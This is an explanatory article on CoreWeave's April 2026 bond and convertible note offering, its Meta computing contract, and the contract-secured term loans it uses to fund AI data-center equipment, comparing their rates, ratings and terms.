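# CoreWeave's April 2026 bond and convertible note offering, and how it borrows on the strength of customer contracts

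## What CoreWeave announced on 9 April 2026

CoreWeave is an American company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. On 9 April 2026 it announced that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had agreed to pay it about $21 billion for computing capacity through 2032. The same day it announced plans to borrow $4.25 billion from large investors: $1.25 billion through ordinary bonds and $3 billion through convertible notes, which are bonds that holders may exchange for shares or their cash value. By 14 April the total had grown to $5.75 billion.

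The large Meta contract and the note offering that CoreWeave announced are legally separate. If CoreWeave stops paying interest on the April notes, their holders have a claim on the company and on the subsidiaries that guarantee the notes, but no special claim on Meta's payments. Some of CoreWeave's other lenders do have that kind of claim, because the company also takes out loans secured directly on particular customer contracts and on the chips that serve them. This difference affects what each kind of debt costs and how much of it CoreWeave can sell. In November 2026, the company ruled out new unsecured borrowing for the time being (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

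### The company and its need for cash

CoreWeave was founded in 2017, opened its cloud platform in 2020 and listed its shares on Nasdaq in March 2025. It fills data centers, mostly leased, with servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, and rents out the capacity along with software for running it. All of its GPUs come from Nvidia because its customers' contracts require it. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025, while the annual net loss grew from $594 million to $1.2 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $3.66 billion and a net loss of $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

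A few customers account for most of this. Microsoft supplied about 67% of revenue in 2025. That September, OpenAI placed an order worth up to about $6.5 billion, and Meta placed one worth up to about $14.2 billion. The April order brought CoreWeave's contracts with Meta to $35 billion (Bloomberg Tax, *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing*, 2026). Customers of this size generally sign take-or-pay contracts, under which they pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it. The average contract length was about five years at the end of 2025.

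CoreWeave has to spend money on a large new customer contract well before the contract brings any in, and larger contracts create larger shortfalls. It orders chips and other equipment in advance, at lead times its suppliers set, and generally orders only what it needs for customers it has already signed. Those customers owe nothing for capacity it has not yet delivered, and then pay over several years.

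CoreWeave fills the gap mostly by borrowing. It wrote in its annual report that its main source of funds is "asset-level debt supported by take-or-pay customer contracts", which it supplements with shares and company-level debt. The April notes are part of that company-level debt.

### How a bond works

A bond (also called a note here) is a loan split into many equal pieces, which investors can trade among themselves. Each piece has a face value, typically $1,000, which the borrower must repay on the maturity date. Until then, the borrower pays a coupon, which is fixed annual interest set as a percentage of face value. The ordinary bonds that CoreWeave sold in April have a coupon of 9.75% and mature on 1 October 2031. For every $1,000 of face value, the company owes $97.50 in interest a year, half each April and half each October.

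The yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price if the borrower pays everything on time. CoreWeave sold these bonds at face value, so the first buyers' yield was the same as the coupon. Suppose the price then dropped to $900 with about five and a half years left. A new buyer would pay less for the same $97.50 a year and would also gain $100 at maturity, so the yield would be a little over 12%. CoreWeave's payments on the bond would not change, but its next bond would have to compete with the old one at 12%. A borrower that expects to borrow again therefore cares about the price of debt it has already sold.

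Rating agencies grade borrowers and their bonds by how likely they are to default. The upper grades are called investment grade. Bonds rated lower are called high-yield, or junk, and pay more interest because investors are less likely to get their money back.

Both April issues are senior unsecured notes. If CoreWeave fails, a secured lender can take the proceeds of the specific assets pledged to it until its loan is repaid in full, and unsecured creditors share whatever is left. "Senior" here means only that the notes rank equally with the company's other ordinary debt. Secured lenders still have first claim on their collateral.

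### Two reports on one day

CoreWeave filed two Form 8-Ks on 9 April. US-listed companies use this form to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, between their quarterly accounts.

One announcement covers an order from Meta. According to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), the order was signed on 31 March, with an initial commitment from Meta of about $21 billion, provided that CoreWeave delivers. The filing contains nothing about borrowing.

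The other, CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the notes, sets out the company's plan to sell $1.25 billion of senior notes due 2031 and $3 billion of convertible notes due 2032. CoreWeave also planned to give the banks handling the convertible notes, the "initial purchasers", an option to buy up to $450 million more of them within a 13-day window. Neither the filing's main text nor its two attached press releases mention Meta.

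Members of the public could not buy the notes in the offering. To sell securities to the public, a company must first register them with the SEC, which takes time and exposes it to strict liability for errors in the prospectus. CoreWeave avoided this by using Rule 144A. Under that rule, a company sells notes to banks, which resell them to "qualified institutional buyers", broadly institutions with at least $100 million invested in securities, on the theory that investors of that size can protect themselves. For the senior notes, CoreWeave also used Regulation S, a similar exemption for buyers outside the United States.

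CoreWeave gained speed. It announced the convertible notes and set their terms on the same day, then delivered them five days later. In return, buyers gave up some ease of resale. CoreWeave warned buyers of the senior notes that no exchange would list the notes, that nobody was obliged to make a market in them, and that buyers might have to bear the risk of holding them indefinitely.

Both reports also distinguish between information that a company "files" and information that it "furnishes". Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets investors sue over a false or misleading statement in a filed document if they relied on it and lost money. Furnished information is also public, but Section 18 does not cover it, and it does not automatically become part of the company's later prospectuses. The general law against securities fraud still applies to it.

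CoreWeave furnished its announcement of the notes and both press releases. For the Meta order, it furnished the press release but described the order under a different heading, Item 8.01, without the disclaimer. That description therefore carries more legal weight than the press release. The legal status of Exhibit 99.3, an investor presentation attached to the notes report, is less clear. CoreWeave wrote that it was "furnishing" the exhibit but put it under Item 8.01, and the disclaimer in that report covers only Item 7.01 and the press releases.

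### What the money was for

CoreWeave intended to use the money from the senior notes for "general corporate purposes", including repayment of existing debt, and to cover the costs of the sale. Part of the money from the convertible notes would pay for a capped call, an option that CoreWeave buys from banks to offset the dilution of its shareholders if noteholders convert their notes into shares. The rest would also go to general corporate purposes.

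The phrase allows CoreWeave to spend the money on almost anything, including chips for Meta, chips for another customer, rent or interest. Some of the money may well pay for the capacity that Meta ordered, but CoreWeave did not promise this, and noteholders would have no special claim on that capacity even if their money paid for it.

CoreWeave was slightly more specific in its investor presentation, where it told prospective buyers of the senior notes that general corporate purposes included capital expenditure, meaning equipment and data centers. It also included a table of its finances before and after the sale, at the sizes then planned. In the table, cash rises from $3,127 million to $7,302 million, an increase of nearly the full $4,250 million planned for the sale, while the amount of every existing loan and bond is unchanged. CoreWeave seems to have wanted the option to repay debt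 rather than to have planned to do so.

### What CoreWeave told bond buyers

CoreWeave marked the presentation "strictly confidential", but anyone can read it as part of the public report. Much of it is a sales pitch about the speed and reliability of the company's cloud. The page with the debt table is the one that matters to a lender.

Lenders often judge a company by dividing its debt by its EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. CoreWeave uses an adjusted version that also leaves out share-based pay and a few smaller items. In 2025 it had a net loss of $1,167 million but adjusted EBITDA of $3,093 million. The biggest adjustment was $2,454 million of depreciation and amortization, largely the falling value of its equipment. Leaving this out is generous, because CoreWeave's chips age quickly and its business depends on having new ones.

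At the end of 2025, CoreWeave's debt was 7.0 times its adjusted EBITDA, a high ratio. CoreWeave also gave bond buyers a projected ratio of 3.3. The projected ratio is lower because EBITDA is more than five times as large, at $16.1 billion, while debt is only about two and a half times as large, at $53.5 billion. About four-fifths of the projected EBITDA, $13.0 billion, is profit that CoreWeave expected from new contracts within 24 months of signing them.

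The projection CoreWeave presented for the bond sale probably includes the Meta order, signed on 31 March, because it counted contracts the company had already announced and others for which it expected to borrow. CoreWeave gave no breakdown by customer, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $13 billion comes from Meta. The company noted in the presentation that no auditor had examined the projection.

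There is a case for the lower ratio, because a fast-growing company borrows for data centers before they earn anything, and comparing that debt with last year's earnings makes the company look worse than it is. CoreWeave left the ratio blank in the table's middle column, which adds the planned notes and a new $8.5 billion loan to the year-end debt. Dividing that column's $34.4 billion by 2025 earnings gives about 11, which is too harsh because the new loan pays for capacity that could not have earned anything in 2025. But the 3.3 ratio is a forecast that holds only if CoreWeave builds on time and its customers pay.

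The same table showed how much CoreWeave owed to secured lenders, who would have first claim on pledged assets, ahead of buyers of the notes. Secured debt was $14.5 billion at the end of 2025. It would be $23.0 billion with the new loan, and it reaches $42.8 billion in the projection. Buyers who relied on the 3.3 were also relying on a forecast in which secured lenders hold about four-fifths of the debt.

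The interest rates in the table suggest how much collateral lowers CoreWeave's borrowing costs. The fixed-rate part of the new $8.5 billion loan costs about 5.9%, compared with coupons of 9.25% and 9% on the unsecured bonds CoreWeave sold in 2025. The rate can also depend on the customer's credit. On one older secured loan, CoreWeave pays 6 to 6.5 percentage points over a benchmark rate when the contract behind the borrowing is investment grade, and would pay 13 points over when it is not.

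### Planned and final sizes

CoreWeave completed both sales on 14 April, at larger sizes than it had planned.

| | Planned on 9 April | Completed by 14 April |
|---|---|---|
| Senior notes due 2031 | $1,250 million | $1,750 million |
| Convertible notes due 2032, without the option | $3,000 million | $3,500 million |
| **Total without the option** | **$4,250 million** | **$5,250 million** |
| Banks' option on more convertible notes | up to $450 million | $500 million, all used |
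| **Total with the option** | **up to $4,700 million** | **$5,750 million** |

The usual comparison, $4.25 billion growing to $5.75 billion, is an increase of 35%. It flatters the sale a little, because the final figure includes the banks' option and the planned one does not. With the option on both sides the increase is 22%. (Readers who check CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the completed sale will find the senior notes at "$1,750,000". This is a misprint for $1,750 million, the amount that CoreWeave (2026) announced when it priced them.)

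CoreWeave was left with about $5.2 billion of the $5.75 billion, before the banks' fees on the senior notes and other expenses. The banks kept $60 million of the convertible money as their discount, and the capped call cost $492 million. Two days after the closing, CoreWeave priced another $1 billion of the same senior notes (CoreWeave, 2026).

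## What Meta committed to pay, and on what conditions

Meta's commitment of about $21 billion combines two purchases. According to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the order that the companies signed on 31 March gives Meta new computing capacity through 20 December 2032. Meta also used an option from an earlier order to take extra capacity through 10 April 2032. CoreWeave did not disclose how the $21 billion divides between the two. In its press release, CoreWeave (2026) described one agreement running to December 2032 and did not mention the option. It said it would spread the capacity over several sites, with some of the first systems built on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and that Meta would use the capacity for inference (running trained AI models).

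The earlier order is probably the one from September 2025. Meta signed it on 25 September, agreed to pay up to about $14.2 billion through 14 December 2031, and received an option to expand it "materially" through 2032, according to TipRanks' *CoreWeave says Meta initially committed to pay up to $14.2B*. The order gave Meta access to Nvidia's GB300 systems, Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025) reported.

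In both cases CoreWeave wrote that Meta had "initially committed" to pay, and that the companies could change the orders by mutual agreement. Meta's payments depend on "satisfaction of delivery and availability of service requirements", and either company may terminate for cause. The $21 billion is therefore what Meta will pay if CoreWeave delivers all the capacity and keeps it running until the end of 2032, not a sum Meta owes today.

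### If the capacity is late or fails

Both orders fall under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, a set of general terms that the companies signed in December 2023. CoreWeave published the agreement in September 2025 with most time limits and caps on damages redacted. Each order form adds its own terms and overrides the master agreement where the two conflict. CoreWeave did not attach the March order form to its April report, so outsiders cannot see its prices or delivery schedule.

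The master agreement contains no delivery dates and no penalty for lateness. Meta can terminate it if CoreWeave commits a material breach and does not fix it within a set number of days after written notice (the number is one of the figures CoreWeave removed). CoreWeave must then refund any fees Meta has paid for service after the termination date. This right covers the whole agreement "including each Order Form", so on its face a serious failure under one order could let Meta end both orders.

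Meta would have reasons to hesitate. It would lose capacity it had planned for, and in August 2026 it would have struggled to get more from CoreWeave, whose chief executive, Michael Intrator, then described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). Meta also couldn't expect much compensation, because the two companies ruled out claims for lost profits and business interruption and capped most other claims. Unless the order form is harsher, CoreWeave mainly risks losing revenue, and perhaps the contract, if it is late.

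CoreWeave is not liable for delays caused by events outside its reasonable control. The agreement's examples include strikes, floods and a "regional shortage of adequate power". If such a delay lasts beyond a set period, Meta may terminate at no cost and recover all its prepaid fees. Meta also stops owing fees for the missing service once the disruption has lasted long enough. The wording implies that Meta keeps paying until then, which would be generous to CoreWeave, although the order form may differ. It is unclear whether a landlord finishing a building late counts as a cause outside CoreWeave's control.

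Once the capacity is running, CoreWeave may take it down for up to 48 hours each quarter for planned maintenance, and for shorter or emergency work as needed, without owing damages. The other reliability targets are in an exhibit that CoreWeave did not publish. Missing them probably reduces the customer's bill, because CoreWeave subtracts expected credits for poor availability when it estimates future revenue.

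### Whether the terms are take-or-pay

In its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), CoreWeave uses "take-or-pay" to describe its multi-year contracts in general. The master agreement with Meta doesn't use the phrase, but its terms have much the same effect as long as CoreWeave delivers.

Under the agreement, a customer that reserves capacity gets exclusive use of a specified amount and type of equipment and pays the fees in its order form. Only on-demand customers pay according to the previous month's use. Meta may not withhold fees or deduct money CoreWeave owes it, and the cap on damages does not limit the fees. The agreement contains no right to cancel for convenience, so Meta can't leave just because it needs fewer chips than it expected.

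If Meta breaks the agreement and CoreWeave terminates it, Meta owes the remaining fees for the full term, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the reserved servers or renting them to someone else. For example, if Meta stopped paying with $10 billion left on an order and CoreWeave re-rented the servers for $6 billion, Meta would still owe $4 billion. This puts the risk of ordering too much on Meta, though CoreWeave still bears the risk that it can't supply what it sold.

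Two other termination rights matter to CoreWeave's creditors. Meta may terminate if one of its direct competitors takes over CoreWeave, which narrows the list of companies that could rescue CoreWeave by buying it. Meta may also terminate if CoreWeave becomes the subject of a bankruptcy petition, when creditors would most want the contract to continue. That right may be hard to enforce, because American bankruptcy law generally stops customers from ending a contract solely because the supplier has filed for bankruptcy. But even if the contract continued, Meta would pay only for working capacity, and a bankrupt CoreWeave would have to find the money to keep it working.

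The companies planned for CoreWeave's borrowing from the start. Neither company may transfer the agreement without the other's consent, but Meta may not refuse a transfer to a CoreWeave affiliate to finance an order, provided the affiliate passes Meta's supplier checks. CoreWeave needs this exception for its loans secured by contracts.

### What revenue backlog measures

CoreWeave totals its customers' commitments in a figure it calls revenue backlog. Its third-quarter 2025 results release, on Business Wire, defines this as remaining performance obligations plus other amounts the company estimates it will recognize as revenue. According to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*, those other amounts come from committed contracts and depend on CoreWeave's ability to deliver.

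Remaining performance obligations (RPO) is a standard accounting measure and is stricter than revenue backlog. It is the contract price of everything CoreWeave has sold but not yet delivered, minus the reductions it expects. In its first-quarter 2026 report, CoreWeave (2026) listed the main reductions as credits for poor availability, revenue it may lose through late delivery, and reserved capacity it has the right to resell. At the end of 2025, it had RPO of $60.7 billion and revenue backlog of $66.8 billion. The $6.1 billion difference was based on CoreWeave's own estimate of what else it would deliver and earn.

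By the end of March 2026, RPO alone had risen by $38.1 billion to $98.8 billion. The new Meta order, which CoreWeave signed on the last day of that month, almost certainly accounts for more than half of the increase. Revenue backlog was about $104 billion at the end of June, excluding more than $25 billion of commitments signed early in the third quarter. It reached about $132.5 billion at the end of September, according to EconoTimes.

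CoreWeave expected to recognize 36% of the $98.8 billion as revenue by March 2028, 39% in the following two years, and the remaining 25% between 2030 and 2033. The new Meta order runs more than a year past October 2031, when CoreWeave must repay the April senior notes, so Meta's last payments will come too late to help repay them.

### Revenue, cash and prepayments

Backlog becomes revenue when CoreWeave delivers the service, but customers may pay well before delivery, on delivery or later. The results for the third quarter of 2026 show how much these measures can differ. The cash figures come from Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026).

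| Measure | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue backlog | Contracted revenue that CoreWeave has not yet earned | about $132.5 billion on 30 September |
| Revenue | Service delivered during the quarter, whether or not customers have paid for it | $3.66 billion |
| Operating cash flow | Cash from customers, minus the cash cost of running the business | $1.98 billion |
| Increase in deferred revenue | New advance payments, minus earlier ones that CoreWeave has since earned | $2.13 billion |

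The amount customers owed CoreWeave for service it had already counted as revenue also rose by $1.74 billion during the quarter. Without the growth in advance payments, CoreWeave's operating cash flow would have been slightly negative.

A prepayment gives CoreWeave cash without changing its backlog. RPO includes amounts that CoreWeave has already billed, and they stay in the total until it delivers the service. At the end of March, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion of deferred revenue. It had therefore already billed up to that much of its $98.8 billion of RPO and presumably received most of it, so a lender who treats the whole backlog as future cash counts that money twice.

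This matters more as CoreWeave relies more on customers for funding. In November 2026 Intrator said the company expected "approximately $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits" within three months (24/7 Wall St., *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout*, 2026). He also told analysts that prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia would meet most of the company's capital needs in 2027 (Wheatley, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, 2026).

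24/7 Wall St. pointed out that customer prepayments do not appear as debt. They are still an obligation, since CoreWeave must supply the service or, in a case like Meta's, refund the unused part if the customer terminates for cause. Global Data Center Hub said prepayments are probably the cheapest capital CoreWeave can raise, given the 7.9% average cost of its debt, but only if customers are not getting lower prices in return. CoreWeave has not disclosed any such discount. With or without a discount, prepayments leave less for customers to pay later, when CoreWeave's bonds fall due.

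### Which customers owe it

CoreWeave reports backlog as a single sum without naming each customer's share, but it has disclosed the share of its largest customer. In November 2025, it put that share at about 35%, down from about 50% a quarter earlier and 85% at the start of the year. In its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that month, the company described each of its new contracts with Meta and OpenAI as "a diversification away from any single customer".

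Based on the order announcements, Meta's two orders total $35.2 billion, or roughly 36% of the RPO at the end of March 2026. Meta's true share was probably a little lower, because CoreWeave had begun to earn revenue from the first order and subtracts expected reductions from both. By the end of September, the same orders equaled about 27% of the larger backlog. Meta's share would be higher if Meta made some of the commitments that CoreWeave signed over the summer. OpenAI's September 2025 order equals at most about 5% of that backlog, but OpenAI already had other business with CoreWeave.

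Current revenue depends on different customers. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of revenue in 2025, and no other customer, including Meta, reached 10%. In the first quarter of 2026 the two largest customers, which CoreWeave did not name, supplied 45% and 20%. So CoreWeave now relies less on Microsoft, partly because it relies much more on Meta. This is an improvement for a lender, because one customer's decision can do less damage. But a few very large companies still supply most of the revenue, and all of them are buying for the same purpose.

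### A data center that opens six months late

Suppose a customer agrees to pay $50 million a month for capacity at one site for six years, from January 2027 to December 2032. The contract adds $3.6 billion to the backlog. If the building opens six months late, on 1 July 2027, the effect depends mostly on whether the contract's end date moves too.

| Outcome | Revenue by 30 June 2027 | Backlog on 30 June 2027 | Revenue over the whole contract |
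|---|---|---|---|
| The site opens on time | $300 million | $3.3 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Late, and the end date moves back six months | none | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Late, and the end date stays the same | none | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Late, and the customer terminates | none | none | none |

A reader cannot detect the delay from the backlog figure alone, whether or not the end date moves. If it moves, CoreWeave has a larger backlog in June than it would have had by opening on time, because it has not yet earned any of the money. If the end date stays, the June backlog is the same as if CoreWeave had opened on time, although the company has permanently lost $300 million. CoreWeave should subtract that sum from RPO as soon as it expects the loss. Revenue backlog could stay higher for longer, because it also includes amounts that CoreWeave estimates it will earn if it delivers.

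If CoreWeave delivers late, it might either lose revenue from Meta's two orders or only receive it later. Both orders have fixed end dates, which suggests that lost months stay lost unless Meta agrees to an extension. But when a developer's late data center made CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast, the company said the contracts had kept their full value and the revenue would arrive in early 2026, according to Statementdog's *CoreWeave Inc (CRWV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

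The delay would leave CoreWeave with less cash in every version. It would normally collect none of the $300 million in fees for January to June, because the customer owes nothing for capacity it hasn't received. If the customer had paid $600 million in advance for the contract's final year, CoreWeave could keep that money during the delay. But under terms like Meta's, it would have to return all of it if the customer terminated for cause, and by then it might well have spent the money on chips. It could rent those chips to someone else once the building opened, perhaps at a higher price if computing power was as scarce as in the third quarter of 2026, when management said its prices rose about 25% in July and another 10% later. Until then, it would owe interest on whatever it had borrowed to buy the chips.

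## Loans secured on a customer contract and its chips

CoreWeave pays for chips before it collects customers' fees, and it covers most of that gap with delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs). It arranges each loan in advance for one or more named contracts, then draws the money in stages as it installs the equipment. Unlike buyers of the April notes, the lenders get a direct claim on what those customers pay.

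The method dates from July 2023, when a CoreWeave subsidiary agreed to borrow $2.3 billion from a group led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar. The same firms led a $7.5 billion loan in May 2024, which Blackstone said would pay for computing capacity that customers had already ordered. The agreements listed in BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc* show that each loan had a different subsidiary as its borrower. CoreWeave still borrows this way, though its lenders, customers and interest rates have changed considerably.

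### How a contract becomes a loan

CoreWeave signs the customer contract and then transfers it to a subsidiary, which becomes the borrower. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for a $3.1 billion loan, signed on 15 May, describes this process in detail. For that loan, the subsidiary took over contracts with two customers, whose names CoreWeave removed from the public version of the agreement.

The subsidiary buys the servers and networking equipment that the contracts call for. The lenders pay for only part of this equipment, and CoreWeave supplies the rest of the money as equity. Under the agreement, equity can include money that the parent company has borrowed. CoreWeave could therefore sell unsecured notes like the ones it sold in April and put the proceeds into a subsidiary as equity. The noteholders' money would then add to the equity that absorbs losses before the secured lenders do.

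Lenders advance their share in stages. The May agreement has a set of funding conditions for each data center:

- The subsidiary owns the equipment, or the lenders have a first claim on it.
- The equipment has arrived at the data center or somewhere close by.
- The rooms that will house it have power, and the site has contracts for enough power to last as long as the customer contract.
- The required insurance is in force.

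These conditions protect the lenders from most of the construction risk. If a building has no power, CoreWeave may have to pay its suppliers from other funds until the building has power. CoreWeave also pays the lenders a fee of 0.5% a year on money it has not yet drawn.

Once the servers are running, the customer's payments go into bank accounts that the subsidiary has pledged to the lenders. The money first pays operating costs such as power and rent, then the interest and principal due that month. The subsidiary may pass what remains to the parent only if it is not in default, has paid the lenders everything due so far and holds a required cash reserve.

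The subsidiary repays most or all of the loan gradually, while the customer is still paying. For an $8.5 billion loan in March 2026, CoreWeave and its lenders set the fixed interest rate by assuming that the average dollar would be repaid in 3.14 years, although the last payment is not due for six years. Gradual repayment suits loans secured on chips because the debt shrinks as the chips lose value.

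Replacing such a loan soon after taking it out is expensive for CoreWeave, even if interest rates have fallen. If it repays the May loan in the first year, it must also pay a "make-whole" amount, which generally compensates lenders for the interest they would have earned. The charge for early repayment is a 2% premium in the second year and 1% in the third.

### What lenders can seize, and when

Under the May agreement, the lenders have a first claim on almost everything the subsidiary owns, including its servers, bank accounts, customer contracts and any data center leases that CoreWeave has transferred to it. They also have a claim on the subsidiary itself, because the holding company above it pledged all of its ownership interests.

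That last pledge may be the most useful. Lenders would usually do better to take over the whole subsidiary and keep serving the customer than to sell its servers, because used chips lose value quickly while the contract brings in revenue as long as the chips work. But they would then need CoreWeave, or someone equally capable, to run the equipment. *AI Compute Infrastructure*, by the rating agency KBRA, lists the ease of replacing the operator among the main credit considerations.

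The loans differ in whether lenders can also pursue the parent. CoreWeave guaranteed the May loan in full, so if the collateral doesn't cover the debt, lenders can claim the rest from the parent, though it pledged none of its own assets to back the guarantee. Its guarantee of the March loan covers only specified "bad acts", which in loans of this type are usually things like fraud or misuse of the borrower's cash. If the chips earn too little to repay the March loan, its lenders have to rely on the subsidiary.

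Both loans have a minimum debt service coverage ratio. The May agreement defines this ratio as the subsidiary's income after operating costs over the last three full months, divided by the interest and scheduled principal due in those months. CoreWeave has to meet the minimum every month after the period for drawing money ends. The calculation leaves out any lump sum due on the final maturity date, so a good ratio does not show that the subsidiary could pay it.

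If the ratio falls too low, the parent can put in cash to raise it. Otherwise the lenders can eventually declare a default and demand the whole loan back. Missed payments, bankruptcy and defaults on certain other debts can also lead to a default, as can what CoreWeave described in its report on the May loan as "certain adverse events" affecting material contracts. The lenders can therefore demand repayment because of trouble with a customer contract, even if the subsidiary has made every payment.

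CoreWeave's summary doesn't list those events, but the May agreement has an earlier stage with a clearer trigger. A "cash trap event" begins if one of the two customer contracts is breached seriously enough to allow termination. Cash traps generally hold back the surplus that would have gone to the parent and keep it available for the lenders. The parent could then lose income from the contract well before any default, perhaps just when it needs cash to fix the problem.

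### The $8.5 billion loan of March 2026

On 30 March 2026, ten days before it announced the notes, CoreWeave agreed its largest loan of this kind, DDTL 4.0. CoreWeave (2026) reported to the SEC that the subsidiary could draw money until June 2027 and must repay all of it by 31 March 2032. The lenders have a claim on the subsidiary itself and nearly all its assets. The loan requires income to exceed debt service by only 15%, a minimum coverage ratio of 1.15.

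Part of the loan has a floating interest rate of 2.25 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark based on the cost of borrowing dollars overnight against US government debt. The rest has a fixed rate of about 5.9%. The floating rate was also below 6% at the time. Moody's rated the loan A3 and another agency, DBRS, rated it A (low), both well inside investment grade. In its press release, CoreWeave called this the first investment-grade financing secured by AI computing equipment and a related customer contract. The subsidiary could borrow about $7.5 billion at first, and the full $8.5 billion once the equipment and contract were running steadily, which CoreWeave called "stabilization".

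CoreWeave named the customer only as a "leading AI enterprise". According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), the customer is Meta, and its contracts behind the loan are worth at least $19 billion. The lenders therefore committed at most about 45 cents for each dollar Meta is due to pay. The rest has to cover operating costs, interest and whatever CoreWeave keeps.

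Most of the loan is probably not for the $21 billion of capacity that CoreWeave announced in April. CoreWeave signed the loan agreement the day before it signed the new Meta order, and said the loan was for services it had already contracted to provide. Some overlap is likely, however, because Meta's September 2025 order is worth at most $14.2 billion, well short of $19 billion, and ends more than three months before the loan does. The difference could come from the extra capacity that Meta took under its option, which is part of the $21 billion and runs until ten days after the loan's final payment date.

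If this is right, CoreWeave had already pledged a few billion dollars of the Meta payments it announced on 9 April to the March lenders. The rest of the new capacity still needed financing, and CoreWeave sought another Meta-backed loan in December 2026.

### The $3.1 billion loan of May 2026

CoreWeave's May loan, DDTL 5.0, pays for equipment to serve "two large, non-investment grade customers", according to CoreWeave (2026). The subsidiary had until the end of September 2026 to draw the money and has until 15 November 2031 to repay it. The interest rate is 4.5 percentage points over SOFR, which is twice the margin on the March loan but half a point less than the banks first discussed with investors. At the May margin, borrowing the full $8.5 billion available under the March loan would have cost CoreWeave about $191 million more in interest a year.

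The terms are also stricter. The minimum coverage ratio is 1.35, and the parent guarantees the whole debt. Moody's still rated the loan Ba2 and Fitch rated it BB+, both below investment grade.

Friedman, in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, treated the two loans as a natural comparison because they have the same parent, the same lead banks and much the same structure, but different customers. He counted a difference of 225 basis points in price and four notches in rating, though the difference is five notches on the scale of Moody's, which rated both loans. The comparison is imperfect because CoreWeave sold the May loan more widely, to investors who can trade it. But the full guarantee and higher coverage ratio should have made the May loan safer. Lenders still charged twice the margin on it, which suggests that they care far more about who the customer is than about CoreWeave's promise to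 pay.

A third loan, DDTL 5.5, relaxed another part of the method in August. In CoreWeave's earlier DDTLs the customer contracts lasted at least as long as the debt, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). This loan runs for about five years, but its contracts average only about three, so the lenders are relying on CoreWeave to renew contracts or find new customers for chips that will by then be several years old. CoreWeave agreed to pay 5.5 percentage points over SOFR. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) shows that the ratings, full guarantee and coverage ratio match those of the May loan. The shorter contracts may therefore explain much of the extra point over that loan, though investors may also have become warier of CoreWeave, or of AI debt in general, since May.

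| | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum loan | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Customers | Meta, according to Bloomberg | Two companies below investment grade | Contracts averaging about three years |
| Ratings | A3 and A (low) | Ba2 and BB+ | Ba2 and BB+ |
| Floating rate | SOFR + 2.25 points | SOFR + 4.5 points | SOFR + 5.5 points |
| Parent guarantee | Only for specified "bad acts" | Full | Full |
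| Minimum coverage ratio | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

The lower rate on CoreWeave's March loan seems to owe more to Meta's credit than to any lasting change in how lenders saw CoreWeave. CoreWeave presented the loan as progress in reducing its cost of capital. *Tens of billions in days* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar, also saw steady improvement in the rates and ratings of its DDTLs, which was a fair reading in April. In July 2025, CoreWeave had agreed to pay 4 percentage points over SOFR on a loan for OpenAI's capacity, according to Pulse 2.0, and by March the margin was down to 2.25 points. But the next two loans, which did not have Meta behind them, cost more than the OpenAI loan.

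### How a loan can be rated above its borrower's parent

In May 2025 Fitch rated CoreWeave BB-, three notches below investment grade, and gave its planned unsecured notes the same rating (Investing.com, *Fitch awards first-time 'BB-' rating to CoreWeave*, 2025). S&P Global Ratings' *Research Update* (2025) put the company one notch lower, at B+, and its unsecured debt at B. Moody's rated the March 2026 loan A3, which is equivalent to A- on Fitch's scale and six notches above Fitch's rating of the company.

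CoreWeave's company rating reflects whether it can pay its debts, which depends on all its customers, its spending plans and its ability to keep borrowing. The March loan's rating differs because it depends mainly on whether Meta will pay for a particular set of servers, and whether anything could stop that money from reaching the lenders.

Several features of the loan protect the lenders. A separate subsidiary holds the contract and the chips, so CoreWeave's other creditors generally can't take them while the loan is unpaid. The subsidiary has few other creditors, because the May agreement lets it take on only $25 million of general debt outside the loan, plus some minor categories. It repays the loan while Meta is still paying, and doesn't have to refinance at the end. If Meta stopped paying, the lenders could seize the chips.

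KBRA, writing about AI hardware in general, similarly says that loans backed by similar chips can carry quite different credit risks, depending on whether lenders expect repayment from a project's own cash flow, the equipment's later value or another company's promise to pay. The March loan's cash flow depends on a promise from Meta, while the August lenders depend more on what the chips can earn after the first contracts end.

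The May loan gives a rough idea of how much the structure raises a loan's rating without a strong customer. Fitch rated the loan BB+, two notches above its rating of CoreWeave a year earlier. This suggests that collateral and a separate borrower account for perhaps two of the six notches between the company and the March loan, and that having Meta as the customer accounts for most of the rest. The split is approximate because the ratings come from different agencies and dates.

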